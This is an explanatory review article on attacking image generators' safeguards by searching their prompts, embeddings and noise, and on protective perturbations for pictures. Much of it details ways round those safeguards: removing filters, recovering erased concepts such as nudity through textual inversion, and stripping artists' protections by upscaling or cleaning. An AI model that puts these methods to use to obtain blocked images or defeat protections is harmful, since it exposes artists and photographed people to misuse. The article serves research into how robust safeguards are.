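# Adversarial optimisation of inputs to image generators and the unsafe outputs it elicits

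## How image generators work and where their safeguards sit

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a text prompt and a block of random noise into a picture. Its developer usually wants to prevent it from producing some pictures, such as sexual or gory scenes, or imitations of a living painter's style. Input optimisation searches the generator's possible inputs (the prompt, the numerical form of the prompt, or the noise) for one whose picture scores high on a chosen objective. If the objective rewards content the developer tried to prevent, the search is an attack. Safety researchers run such attacks to test safeguards, and people who want the forbidden pictures can use the same methods.

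Most of the published work concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of generators whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) have been free to download since 2022. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), attributes this to how widely the open model spread. Stable Diffusion is also the best worked example because every stage can be inspected.

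### From a prompt to a picture

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into a text embedding, a list of numbers that guides the rest of the generation process. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the embedding has 77 token positions with 768 numbers each.

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate images in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the bits in a digital image record detail nobody can see. They therefore trained an encoder that shrinks a picture's height and width by a factor *f*, producing a compressed form called the latent, and a decoder that restores the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses *f* = 8 and four channels,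 so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

Training teaches a network, the denoiser, to spot noise. Take a photograph of a church, encode it as the latent $z_0$, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so at the last step $T$ almost nothing of the church remains. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step and the text embedding $c$ of the caption, and its output is a guess at the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average squared error of that guess:

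$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

A network can predict the noise in a half-obscured picture of a church only if its weights encode a good deal about what churches look like. The network's ability to generate pictures of churches comes from this information.

To make a new picture, the generator runs the process backwards from pure noise. It draws an initial noise $z_T$ of 16,384 independent standard normal numbers (the seed is the number that fixes this draw) and removes a little noise at a time. The early samplers also added fresh random noise at every step and needed as many as a thousand steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training objective depends only on how noisy each $z_t$ is relative to the clean image, and leaves open how one step leads to the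 next. The same trained network therefore supports a whole family of samplers, with a dial for the amount of fresh noise. Turning the dial to zero gives their method, DDIM. Each step first estimates the finished latent,

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

and then puts back slightly less noise than before:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

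After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a pixel image of the church. DDIM produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the older sampler.

Neither formula contains a random term, so the same weights, prompt, initial noise and sampler settings give the same church every time, apart from rounding differences between machines. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) describes the image as uniquely determined by the initial latent. This helps someone searching over inputs, because an input that works once will work again with the same settings. With a sampler that keeps adding fresh noise, the searcher would also have to fix those later draws or settle for an input that works on average.

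Song and colleagues also found that images generated from the same initial noise share high-level features even when the number of steps differs. The noise therefore determines a fair amount of what the image will show, so it is worth searching on its own.

Some newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise towards an image, and the sampler follows it in small steps. Stable Diffusion 3 works this way, and *FLUX 3* (2026), the German company Black Forest Labs' July announcement of its main model, describes a flow model trained jointly on images, video and audio. These models still use initial noise and deterministic sampling. Autoregressive generators instead build the image token by token, with chance entering at each token. They have no single block of starting noise to search, but a search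 over prompts applies equally to them.

### How guidance strengthens the prompt

The text embedding enters the denoiser through layers called cross-attention. Two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn the embedding into keys $K$ and values $V$, while the half-finished picture supplies queries $Q$. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Each region of the picture thus receives a weighted mixture of the values, and the region where the spire will stand gives a heavy weight to the token "church".

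On its own this often produces pictures that follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they dropped the caption at random, so that one network learned to denoise both with a prompt and without one (written ∅). At sampling time the generator makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

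$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At $s = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, each step moves further in the direction in which the word "church" changes the prediction. The bracketed term approximates the gradient of an implicit classifier that measures how much likelier the current latent is with the prompt than without it. As $s$ rises, the images become more recognisable as churches but less varied.

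### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can check the request before generation, change the model, or check the picture afterwards.

A prompt filter, which may be a list of banned words or a trained classifier, blocks requests before the generator makes an image. An image filter checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules. The first public Stable Diffusion came with a simple image filter that replaced a flagged picture with a black rectangle. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that anyone with the code could easily switch this filter off.

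Developers can build safeguards into the model itself in several ways, one of which is to filter the training data. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a dataset from which it had removed explicit images, and the training took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests and counted the images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, a reduction of slightly less than half. Users also complained that image quality had suffered. Safety tuning, which is further training that steers a finished model away from unwanted content, takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, as does concept erasure.

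Some methods fall between these places. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, uses guidance to push each denoising step away from unwanted content. It acts during generation but is implemented in the sampling code, so a user who runs the model at home can delete it as easily as a filter.

Each developer writes and revises its own rules about what its safeguards should block, so "unsafe output" has no single definition across services. Researchers use a rougher list. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and politically sensitive images, and work on erasure adds copyrighted styles. Companies in different countries probably disagree about what counts as "politically sensitive". Whether an attack succeeded therefore depends on whose rule is applied. Much of the research avoids this difficulty by erasing something harmless from the model, such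 as a church or Van Gogh's brushwork, and checking whether an attack can bring it back.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure, which many papers call concept unlearning, edits a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Two methods from 2023 became the usual baselines, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still used both this October.

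The method of Gandikota and colleagues, called ESD for Erased Stable Diffusion, fine-tunes the denoiser with nothing but the name of the concept. It keeps one frozen copy of the model (weights $\theta_0$) and trains another ($\theta$). The copy in training produces a partly denoised picture of a church, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in it twice, with the prompt "church" and with no prompt. Training then pulls the new model's prediction for "church" towards this target:

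$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign flipped, and $\eta$ sets the strength. At $\eta = 1$, the target is the same distance from the prompt-free prediction as the old church prediction was, but in the opposite direction. Ordinary guidance at sampling time then strengthens the erasure, because it exaggerates the effect of the word "church", which now points away from churches.

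The effect of erasing a concept depends largely on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which mostly weakens the link between the word and the image. Erasing Van Gogh this way removed his style from prompts that named him and left other painters' styles nearly intact. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoiser instead, and it also removed elements of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. This broader effect is a drawback for erasing styles but useful for erasing nudity, since a prompt can lead to nudity without mentioning it.

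*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack which searched for prompts succeeded 73% of the time against a model from which ESD had erased nudity. The 2023 paper was therefore too optimistic in presenting the erasure as permanent and impossible for users to circumvent even with access to the weights.

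The other baseline, UCE, involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrite the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ directly. The editor draws up a list $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a harmless replacement, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. "Church" might map to "building", and a painter's name to "art". Writing $c_i$ for the embedding of a concept to erase, $c_i^{*}$ for its replacement and $c_j$ for a concept to preserve, the new matrix $W$ minimises

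$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum makes the word "church" produce the keys and values of "building". The second holds everything on the preserve list where it was. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i\in E} W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}c_i^{T} + \sum_{j\in P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j\in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

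The edit takes less than a minute and scales up to a point. The experimenters erased growing numbers of artists and tracked two scores. CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better), and FID measures how far generated pictures as a group differ from real ones (lower is better). The unedited model scored 31.3 on CLIP and 14.5 on FID. Erasing 100 artists barely changed the scores, to 30.1 and 15.1, but erasing 500 badly damaged the model, which then scored 21.1 and 72.4. Later methods go further. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one that handles more than 1,000 edits at once, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) refines the closed-form approach to make the edited matrix sparse, with most of its entries at zero.

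UCE's objective constrains the matrices only at the embeddings on the two lists. This matters for input optimisation because some other embedding, one that no ordinary description of a church would produce, may still lead the rest of the network to draw a church. Both methods also assume that the initial noise is random, whereas inversion supplies noise computed from a given image so as to reproduce it.

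It is less clear how well any of this transfers to current generators. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers tested most training-based methods on the older denoiser design, and that fine-tuning models of today's size takes a great deal of compute. Closed-form edits still take little compute, but they leave traces of the concept if they are weak and spoil the pictures if they are strong. ESD's loss does have a version for velocity predictions, which *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses as a baseline. Kumar and colleagues propose a substitute for the one layer through which the text signal enters the generator, with concept-specific features that they can switch off. They call the change non-removable even for users who hold the weights. That seems too strong for a model like FLUX.1-dev, which they tested, because the original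 weights are already public and a user can put the old layer back.

### Who controls which input

An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if any number in the input changed slightly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send requests and look at the results. In practice, people who run open weights on their own hardware generally have white-box access, while customers of a closed service generally have black-box access.

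| | Open weights, run locally | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full control | Yes, subject to the prompt filter |
| Uploaded images | Full control | Usually |
| Text embedding | Full control | No |
| Initial noise | Full control, number by number | At most a choice of seed |
| Prompt and image filters | User can remove them | Developer runs them |
| Gradients | Yes | No |

When a model's weights are open, only safeguards built into the weights can constrain a determined user, and that user can try to remove them by fine-tuning the model. A closed service can combine all three kinds of safeguard and also monitor for suspicious series of requests.

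Both kinds of generator are in wide use in late 2026. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open model with 5.6 billion parameters and a downloadable base version meant for fine-tuning. Ideogram 4.0 and the older Stable Diffusion 3.5 can also be downloaded. The best-known closed services are OpenAI's, Google's Nano Banana models and Midjourney. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that its users make 4 billion images a week. At that rate, they make 12 billion in three weeks, as many as the 2024 survey credited to Stable Diffusion in total, which was then about 80% of all AI images online.

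Some models are available with either white-box or black-box access. According to *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026), Black Forest Labs sells its newest model as a paid service and also licenses FLUX weights to businesses to run on their own machines. Licensees have white-box access, and everyone else has black-box access. The service returns a one-megapixel picture in three seconds, so a customer sending one request at a time can generate about 1,200 an hour. That rate matters a great deal for a black-box search, which can only proceed by trial.

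## How input optimisation differs from adversarial perturbation

Researchers who search a generator's inputs usually call the search an adversarial attack. The phrase comes from older research on image classifiers, where an attacker adds a small, bounded change (an adversarial perturbation) to an existing picture so that the classifier mislabels it. Both kinds of attack can follow gradients towards unusual inputs, but they work under different constraints. A defence with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations can fail almost completely against images found by searching a generator.

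### Small changes to an existing picture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture by adding a pattern that people can hardly see. They found the pattern by maximising the network's prediction error. The same pattern could mislead a second network trained on different pictures.

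The now standard definition comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let $x$ be a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ a loss that is high when the classifier gives $y$ a low probability. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

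The condition under the maximum prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$. A typical $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of digital colour. The bound hides the attack and also keeps the correct label the same. A photograph of a church that has changed this little still shows a church, so nobody needs to check the label again.

Why should such a small change matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with some arithmetic about linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so changing the picture by $\delta$ changes the score by $w^{T}\delta$. The worst change within the bound moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Take a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and suppose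 that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The score then moves by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a church, this is enough to raise the probability from 10% to more than 90%. Now move every pixel by the same amount but choose the signs at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only

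$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

which takes the probability from 10% to about 10.1%. The worst direction is 388 times as effective as a typical random one, and the gap grows with the number of pixels. A classifier can therefore cope with ordinary camera noise and still be helpless against a chosen pattern of the same strength.

A deep network has no single set of weights on its pixels, but the gradient of the loss plays a similar role close to a given picture. The fast gradient sign method uses it directly:

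$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, although people could still read the digits easily. Training the network on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training it on random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 91%.

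A single step has its limits. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method produced error rates of 63% to 69% on the large ImageNet collection for every $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32 colour steps. A change sixteen times as large hardly helped, presumably because the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient each time:

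$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the team concluded that other gradient methods would be unlikely to do much better. They then trained networks on the examples the search found. Against the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was above 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on small colour photographs.

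The linear explanation has not held up as well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured a network's response along the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient version and found that the slope changed more often than along a random line. High dimension is enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable, but the vulnerability of deep networks must have some further cause.

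### Searching for an input from scratch

Input optimisation needs no picture to begin with. Write $G(p,z)$ for the image that a generator makes from prompt $p$ and initial noise $z$, and $s$ for the surrogate score, which might be the probability that a classifier assigns to "church". The search solves

$$\max_{(p,z)\in A} s\big(G(p,z)\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs that the generator could plausibly receive. For a prompt, this could mean any text short enough for the encoder, or only text that reads like English. For noise, it means numbers that could have come from the usual random draw. The winning input need not resemble the one from which the search started, and neither need the picture.

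| | Adversarial perturbation | Input optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An existing picture with a known label | Any prompt, embedding or random noise |
| Constraint | No pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$ | The generator could plausibly receive the input |
| Model under attack | Usually a classifier | A generator and its safeguards |
| Failure | A wrong label | An image that should not exist |
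| Evidence of failure | The original label still applies | Someone has to judge the new image |

The surrogate score usually comes from a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a developer has erased churches from a generator. A search can raise the score for "church" by finding a picture of a church, which is a failure of the generator, or by finding a picture with no church in it that the classifier mislabels. The objective is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the picture to tell them apart. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the high-scoring images in such a search came from classifier errors until it combined several more robust classifiers.

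### Using a generator to attack a classifier

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) set out to produce these classifier errors on purpose. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and a classifier label differently. The image does not have to be close to an existing picture. Perturbed pictures that people still label correctly but the classifier does not are a special case.

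To find such images they used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an older type of generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. Theirs could draw a requested digit. To make a classifier $f$ read a drawn 3 as an 8, they searched for noise $z$ that minimised

$$-\log f(8 \mid G(z,3)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\} \;-\; \lambda_2\log c(3 \mid G(z,3))$$

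The first term rewards the wrong label. The second keeps each of the $m$ noise values near a random starting value $z_i^0$, so the searches don't all end at the same image. The third uses a separate classifier, $c$, which should still recognise a 3. This classifier stands in for human opinion during the search, but five people also labelled every finished image.

Song, Shu and colleagues tried an untargeted version of the search, in which any wrong label would do, on two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof about perturbations. For the stronger classifier, the proof implied that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 5.8% of pictures. This classifier got all the images found by the search wrong, while people recognised 88.8% of them as the intended digit. The researchers noted that they had not broken the defence, because the proof covers small changes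 to existing pictures and these images were new.

This method is input optimisation, although the model that fails is a classifier, so the same method can evidently be used against different kinds of model. Input optimisation and adversarial perturbation are also more similar than they look. If a lookup table of existing pictures replaces the generator, and the search may add a little noise to the picture it picks, the objective becomes much like that of the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent. The two attacks differ mathematically mostly in the set of images that the search may reach.

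### Early attacks on generators

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, offer a much clearer case of input optimisation, because the generator itself fails. They took GANs trained on one kind of picture and searched for input noise that would make them reproduce pictures of another kind. They imagined that an attacker might use this method on a website that lets visitors supply the noise, making the owner's generator produce offensive images.

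The website in their scenario runs a statistical test on the noise and rejects anything that does not look like a normal random draw. The attacker must therefore match the target image $\dot x$ while keeping the noise plausible, which leads to the objective

$$\min_z\; d\big(\dot x,\,G(z)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,\big(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i(z)\big)^2$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two images, $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th moment of genuine noise (the first is its mean), $\tilde\mu_i(z)$ is the same quantity computed from the attacker's noise, and $\omega_i$ is a weight. At least 99% of the resulting inputs passed the test in every setting. For a GAN trained on small photographs, the average squared error was 0.0106 with 100 noise values and 0.0037 with 512, compared with 0.0089 and 0.0027 without the plausibility penalty. The penalty thus made the copies somewhat worse, but using a longer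 input reduced the error by far more than the penalty increased it.

Input optimisation is harder to distinguish from adversarial perturbation when an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph given to a generator. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, studied autoencoders, which compress a picture into a latent and then reconstruct the picture from it. In their scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of pictures. An attacker gives the sender what looks like a picture of a kitten, but the receiver's decoder turns its latent into a different picture, such as a request for money. One of their methods changes the kitten picture slightly until its latent resembles that of the attacker's chosen picture. Another method trains a classifier on the latents and attacks the classifier, but this often gave poor reconstructions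 because the classifier made wrong predictions with high confidence on latents far from its training data.

This is best called adversarial perturbation, since the attacker makes a bounded change to an existing input and the model then errs. It matters little that the error is a picture rather than a label. The change is bounded because the sender must still believe that the input is about a kitten. The same reasoning applies to image-to-image models, which redraw a picture using a prompt. An outsider who tampers with someone else's photograph must keep the change small, but users who upload their own pictures have nobody to deceive and can search over the whole picture as freely as over a prompt, as long as the result passes any check on uploads.

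An image filter is a classifier, so pixel changes that make it miss a forbidden picture are adversarial perturbation in the original sense. By then the generator has already produced the picture. Such changes are useful mainly against filters on uploaded pictures, including those of other websites where the user posts the result. A closed service passes the picture from generator to filter without letting the user alter it, and someone running open weights can simply remove the filter. To get past a closed service's output filter, an attacker has to search for a prompt whose picture both shows the target and passes the filter, which is input optimisation again. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a protective use of the same weakness, in which perturbations make an editing service's moderation reject a harmless photograph so that strangers cannot use the service to alter it.

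### Perturbations that protect pictures

Several other tools also use adversarial perturbation for defence. The person who adds the perturbation owns the picture, and the model under attack belongs to whoever wants to copy or alter it. Artists use a program called Glaze against style mimicry, in which a forger fine-tunes a generator on an artist's work. PhotoGuard is for photographs that someone might edit into a forgery. In its cheaper version, the owner solves

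$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{grey}})\rVert$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder that turns pictures into latents and $x_{\text{grey}}$ is a plain grey image. The photograph looks almost unchanged, but the editing model starts from a latent that has moved towards featureless grey. Glaze and a similar tool called Mist also target the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoiser's prediction error.

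*Glaze* (2023) describes the Glaze program as no permanent solution and notes that forgers can still use artworks collected before its release. By June 2023, artists had downloaded the program more than 740,000 times.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures per artist, after trying four ways of weakening the protection, and asked crowd workers to compare the results with mimicry based on unprotected art. All three tools were easy to bypass. One very effective method adds random noise to the picture and runs it through a standard upscaling model, which removes the protection along with the noise. Merely switching to another common fine-tuning script weakened Glaze considerably. Glaze's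 developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study.

An update like that helps only with pictures the artist has not yet published. Hönig and colleagues regard this as the basic problem, since the artist has to act first and the forger can keep a downloaded picture until a better tool appears. Developers who release a generator's weights have much the same problem, because they cannot recall the copies when someone invents a new way to search the inputs.

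In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-to-image models to clean up protected pictures, and removed or weakened the protection in eight case studies. In one, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. A classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the generated pictures. That figure rose to 74.6% when FLUX cleaned the paintings first, compared with 48.2% for a purpose-built attack. The imitation was still imperfect, since Van Gogh was the top guess only 4.1% of the time. But more advanced models generally removed protections better, which suggests that a protected picture published today will become less safe with time.

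Photographs can lose their protection without anyone trying to remove it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that owners compute the perturbation against one particular model, while an innocent user may open the picture in another. Editing software also shrinks large photographs first, and reducing width and height by a factor of four leaves about one sixteenth of the energy of a noise-like perturbation. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 160 photographs. They used LPIPS, a score for visible difference that is zero for identical pictures, to compare edits of protected and unprotected copies. For PhotoGuard perturbations computed at one megapixel, the difference was 0.186 when the software halved the photograph's width and height, and 0.077 when it divided them by eight. Their own method, which repeatedly strengthens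 the perturbation at whichever size it is weakest, kept the difference above 0.46 throughout. Ordinary JPEG compression still weakened it seriously, cutting the worst-case difference from 0.398 to 0.150 in a smaller test.

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tests whether the person editing a protected image still gets a realistic picture that follows the instruction. This seems a better test than measuring how much the protection changes the edit, since a very different edit may still be a convincing forgery.

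The best recent result from roughly this kind of test is in *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), which disrupts the attention layers through which an editing model looks up details in the original photograph. With full access to FLUX.2 and changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, *VETO* cut the share of successful edits from 81% to 3.3% over 300 tasks. On four other versions of FLUX.2, edits of the same protected pictures succeeded at most 6% of the time. But cropping and JPEG compression substantially weakened the protection. A sturdier version was optimised over many randomly transformed copies and allowed changes of 8/255. After the sort of compression and resizing that social media sites apply, edits of these pictures still succeeded 55% as often as edits of unprotected ones.

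Two other methods have more encouraging results. *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that its protection survived seven ways of cleaning a picture, all of which readily defeated older protections. *DiE-VL* (November 2026) reports protection that works across several editing models without access to their weights and survives compression and resizing. Neither has yet faced years of outside attempts to break it, as Glaze and Mist have, and the record of those two is a reason for caution. Closed services are a further difficulty. *MIRAGE* found that earlier protections designed to carry over between models spoiled some edits by a local Flux model, but proprietary services still produced high-quality pictures.

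For now, protective perturbations seem useful against casual misuse of a photograph with a known model, but unreliable against anyone who processes the photograph first. They also work only when the generator is given the protected photograph, so, as Grebe and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot stop it from making unsafe images from a prompt alone.

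## Searching the text: prompts and text embeddings

Everyone who uses an image generator controls the prompt, so most research on input optimisation searches the text. The search can run over words or over embeddings, the numbers the model converts words into. Embeddings are much easier to search, but a closed service takes its prompts as text, so an attacker can use an optimised embedding against it only by turning it back into words.

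### Why numbers are easier to search than words

Stable Diffusion 1.x has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Each has an entry in a lookup table, a token vector of 768 numbers, and the text encoder combines the vectors of a whole prompt into the text embedding. Someone who wants to add just five tokens to a prompt has

$$49{,}408^5 \approx 3\times10^{23}$$

combinations to choose from. With a generator that takes three seconds per picture, trying them all would take about 28 quadrillion years.

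Trial and error is impractical because a vocabulary has no order in which small changes have small effects. The token listed after "church" may have nothing to do with churches. But five token vectors consist of 3,840 numbers that an attacker can change by any amount, and the network responds smoothly to these changes. An attacker with white-box access can therefore follow the gradient.

Computing a gradient through the full generation of an image takes a lot of compute, because each image requires dozens of denoising steps. The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a team that avoided this by comparing text embeddings rather than images. Most of the gradient methods below instead score the prompt on a single denoising step, chosen at random each time.

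### Textual inversion and the first broad test of erasure

The basic technique was invented for a harmless purpose. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, wanted to let people put their own teapot or favourite toy into generated scenes. Their method, textual inversion, takes three to five pictures of the thing and learns a token vector $v$ for a made-up word that stands for it:

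$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text embedding of a neutral sentence containing the made-up word. The loss is the one used to train the denoiser, but the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the vector changes. If the model can remove the noise from pictures of the teapot when given the new word, it can usually draw the teapot too. One vector captured details that people's written descriptions missed, and the method also worked for artistic styles.

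In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used textual inversion to test concept erasure. They suspected that erasure methods were really filtering inputs, and that a vector other than the one for "church" might still make the model generate churches. If so, textual inversion on a few photographs of churches should find that vector.

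The attack was tested against seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five change the weights: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not (which weakens the denoiser's attention to the concept's name), Ablating Concepts (which retrains the name to produce something related) and Selective Amnesia (which trains the model to generate substitute images while protecting weights that matter for other content). The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, change only the guidance. The attacker had the weights, knew the erasure method and could find example images, but was not allowed to change the weights, because anyone who could do so could fine-tune the concept back in. The attack is therefore more useful as a diagnostic test than as a prediction of what a determined user would do.

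Plain textual inversion worked on the five edited models but failed against negative prompts, which replace the prompt-free prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted concept. Pham and colleagues changed the objective so that guidance with the negative prompt and the new word would give the same result as ordinary guidance with the word "church". Writing $\epsilon(c)$ for the prediction with "church", $\epsilon(v)$ for the one with the new word and $s$ for the guidance strength, the search aims for

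$$\epsilon(c) + s\,[\epsilon(v)-\epsilon(c)] = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

which rearranges to

$$\epsilon(v)-\epsilon(\varnothing) = \Big(2-\frac{1}{s}\Big)\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

At the common guidance strength of 7.5, the new word must change the prediction 1.87 times as much as "church" does. An ordinary word is unlikely to do that, but a vector that need not correspond to any word can. Safe Latent Diffusion needed a similar correction. Its guidance at each step depends on the previous steps, so the correction used an approximation to save memory.

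For objects, the team generated 500 pictures of each of ten classes and ran a standard image classifier on them. The table gives the percentage that the classifier recognised before and after the attack. For the unedited model, it recognised 79.6% of the churches and 77.9% on average across the classes.

| Erasure method | Church, before | Church, after | Ten objects, before | Ten objects, after |
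|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.8 | 87.4 | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| UCE | 10.0 | 82.2 | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.4 | 72.6 | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 56.2 | 65.6 | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Negative prompts | 25.4 | 78.4 | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 20.6 | 72.0 | 23.0 | 79.5 |

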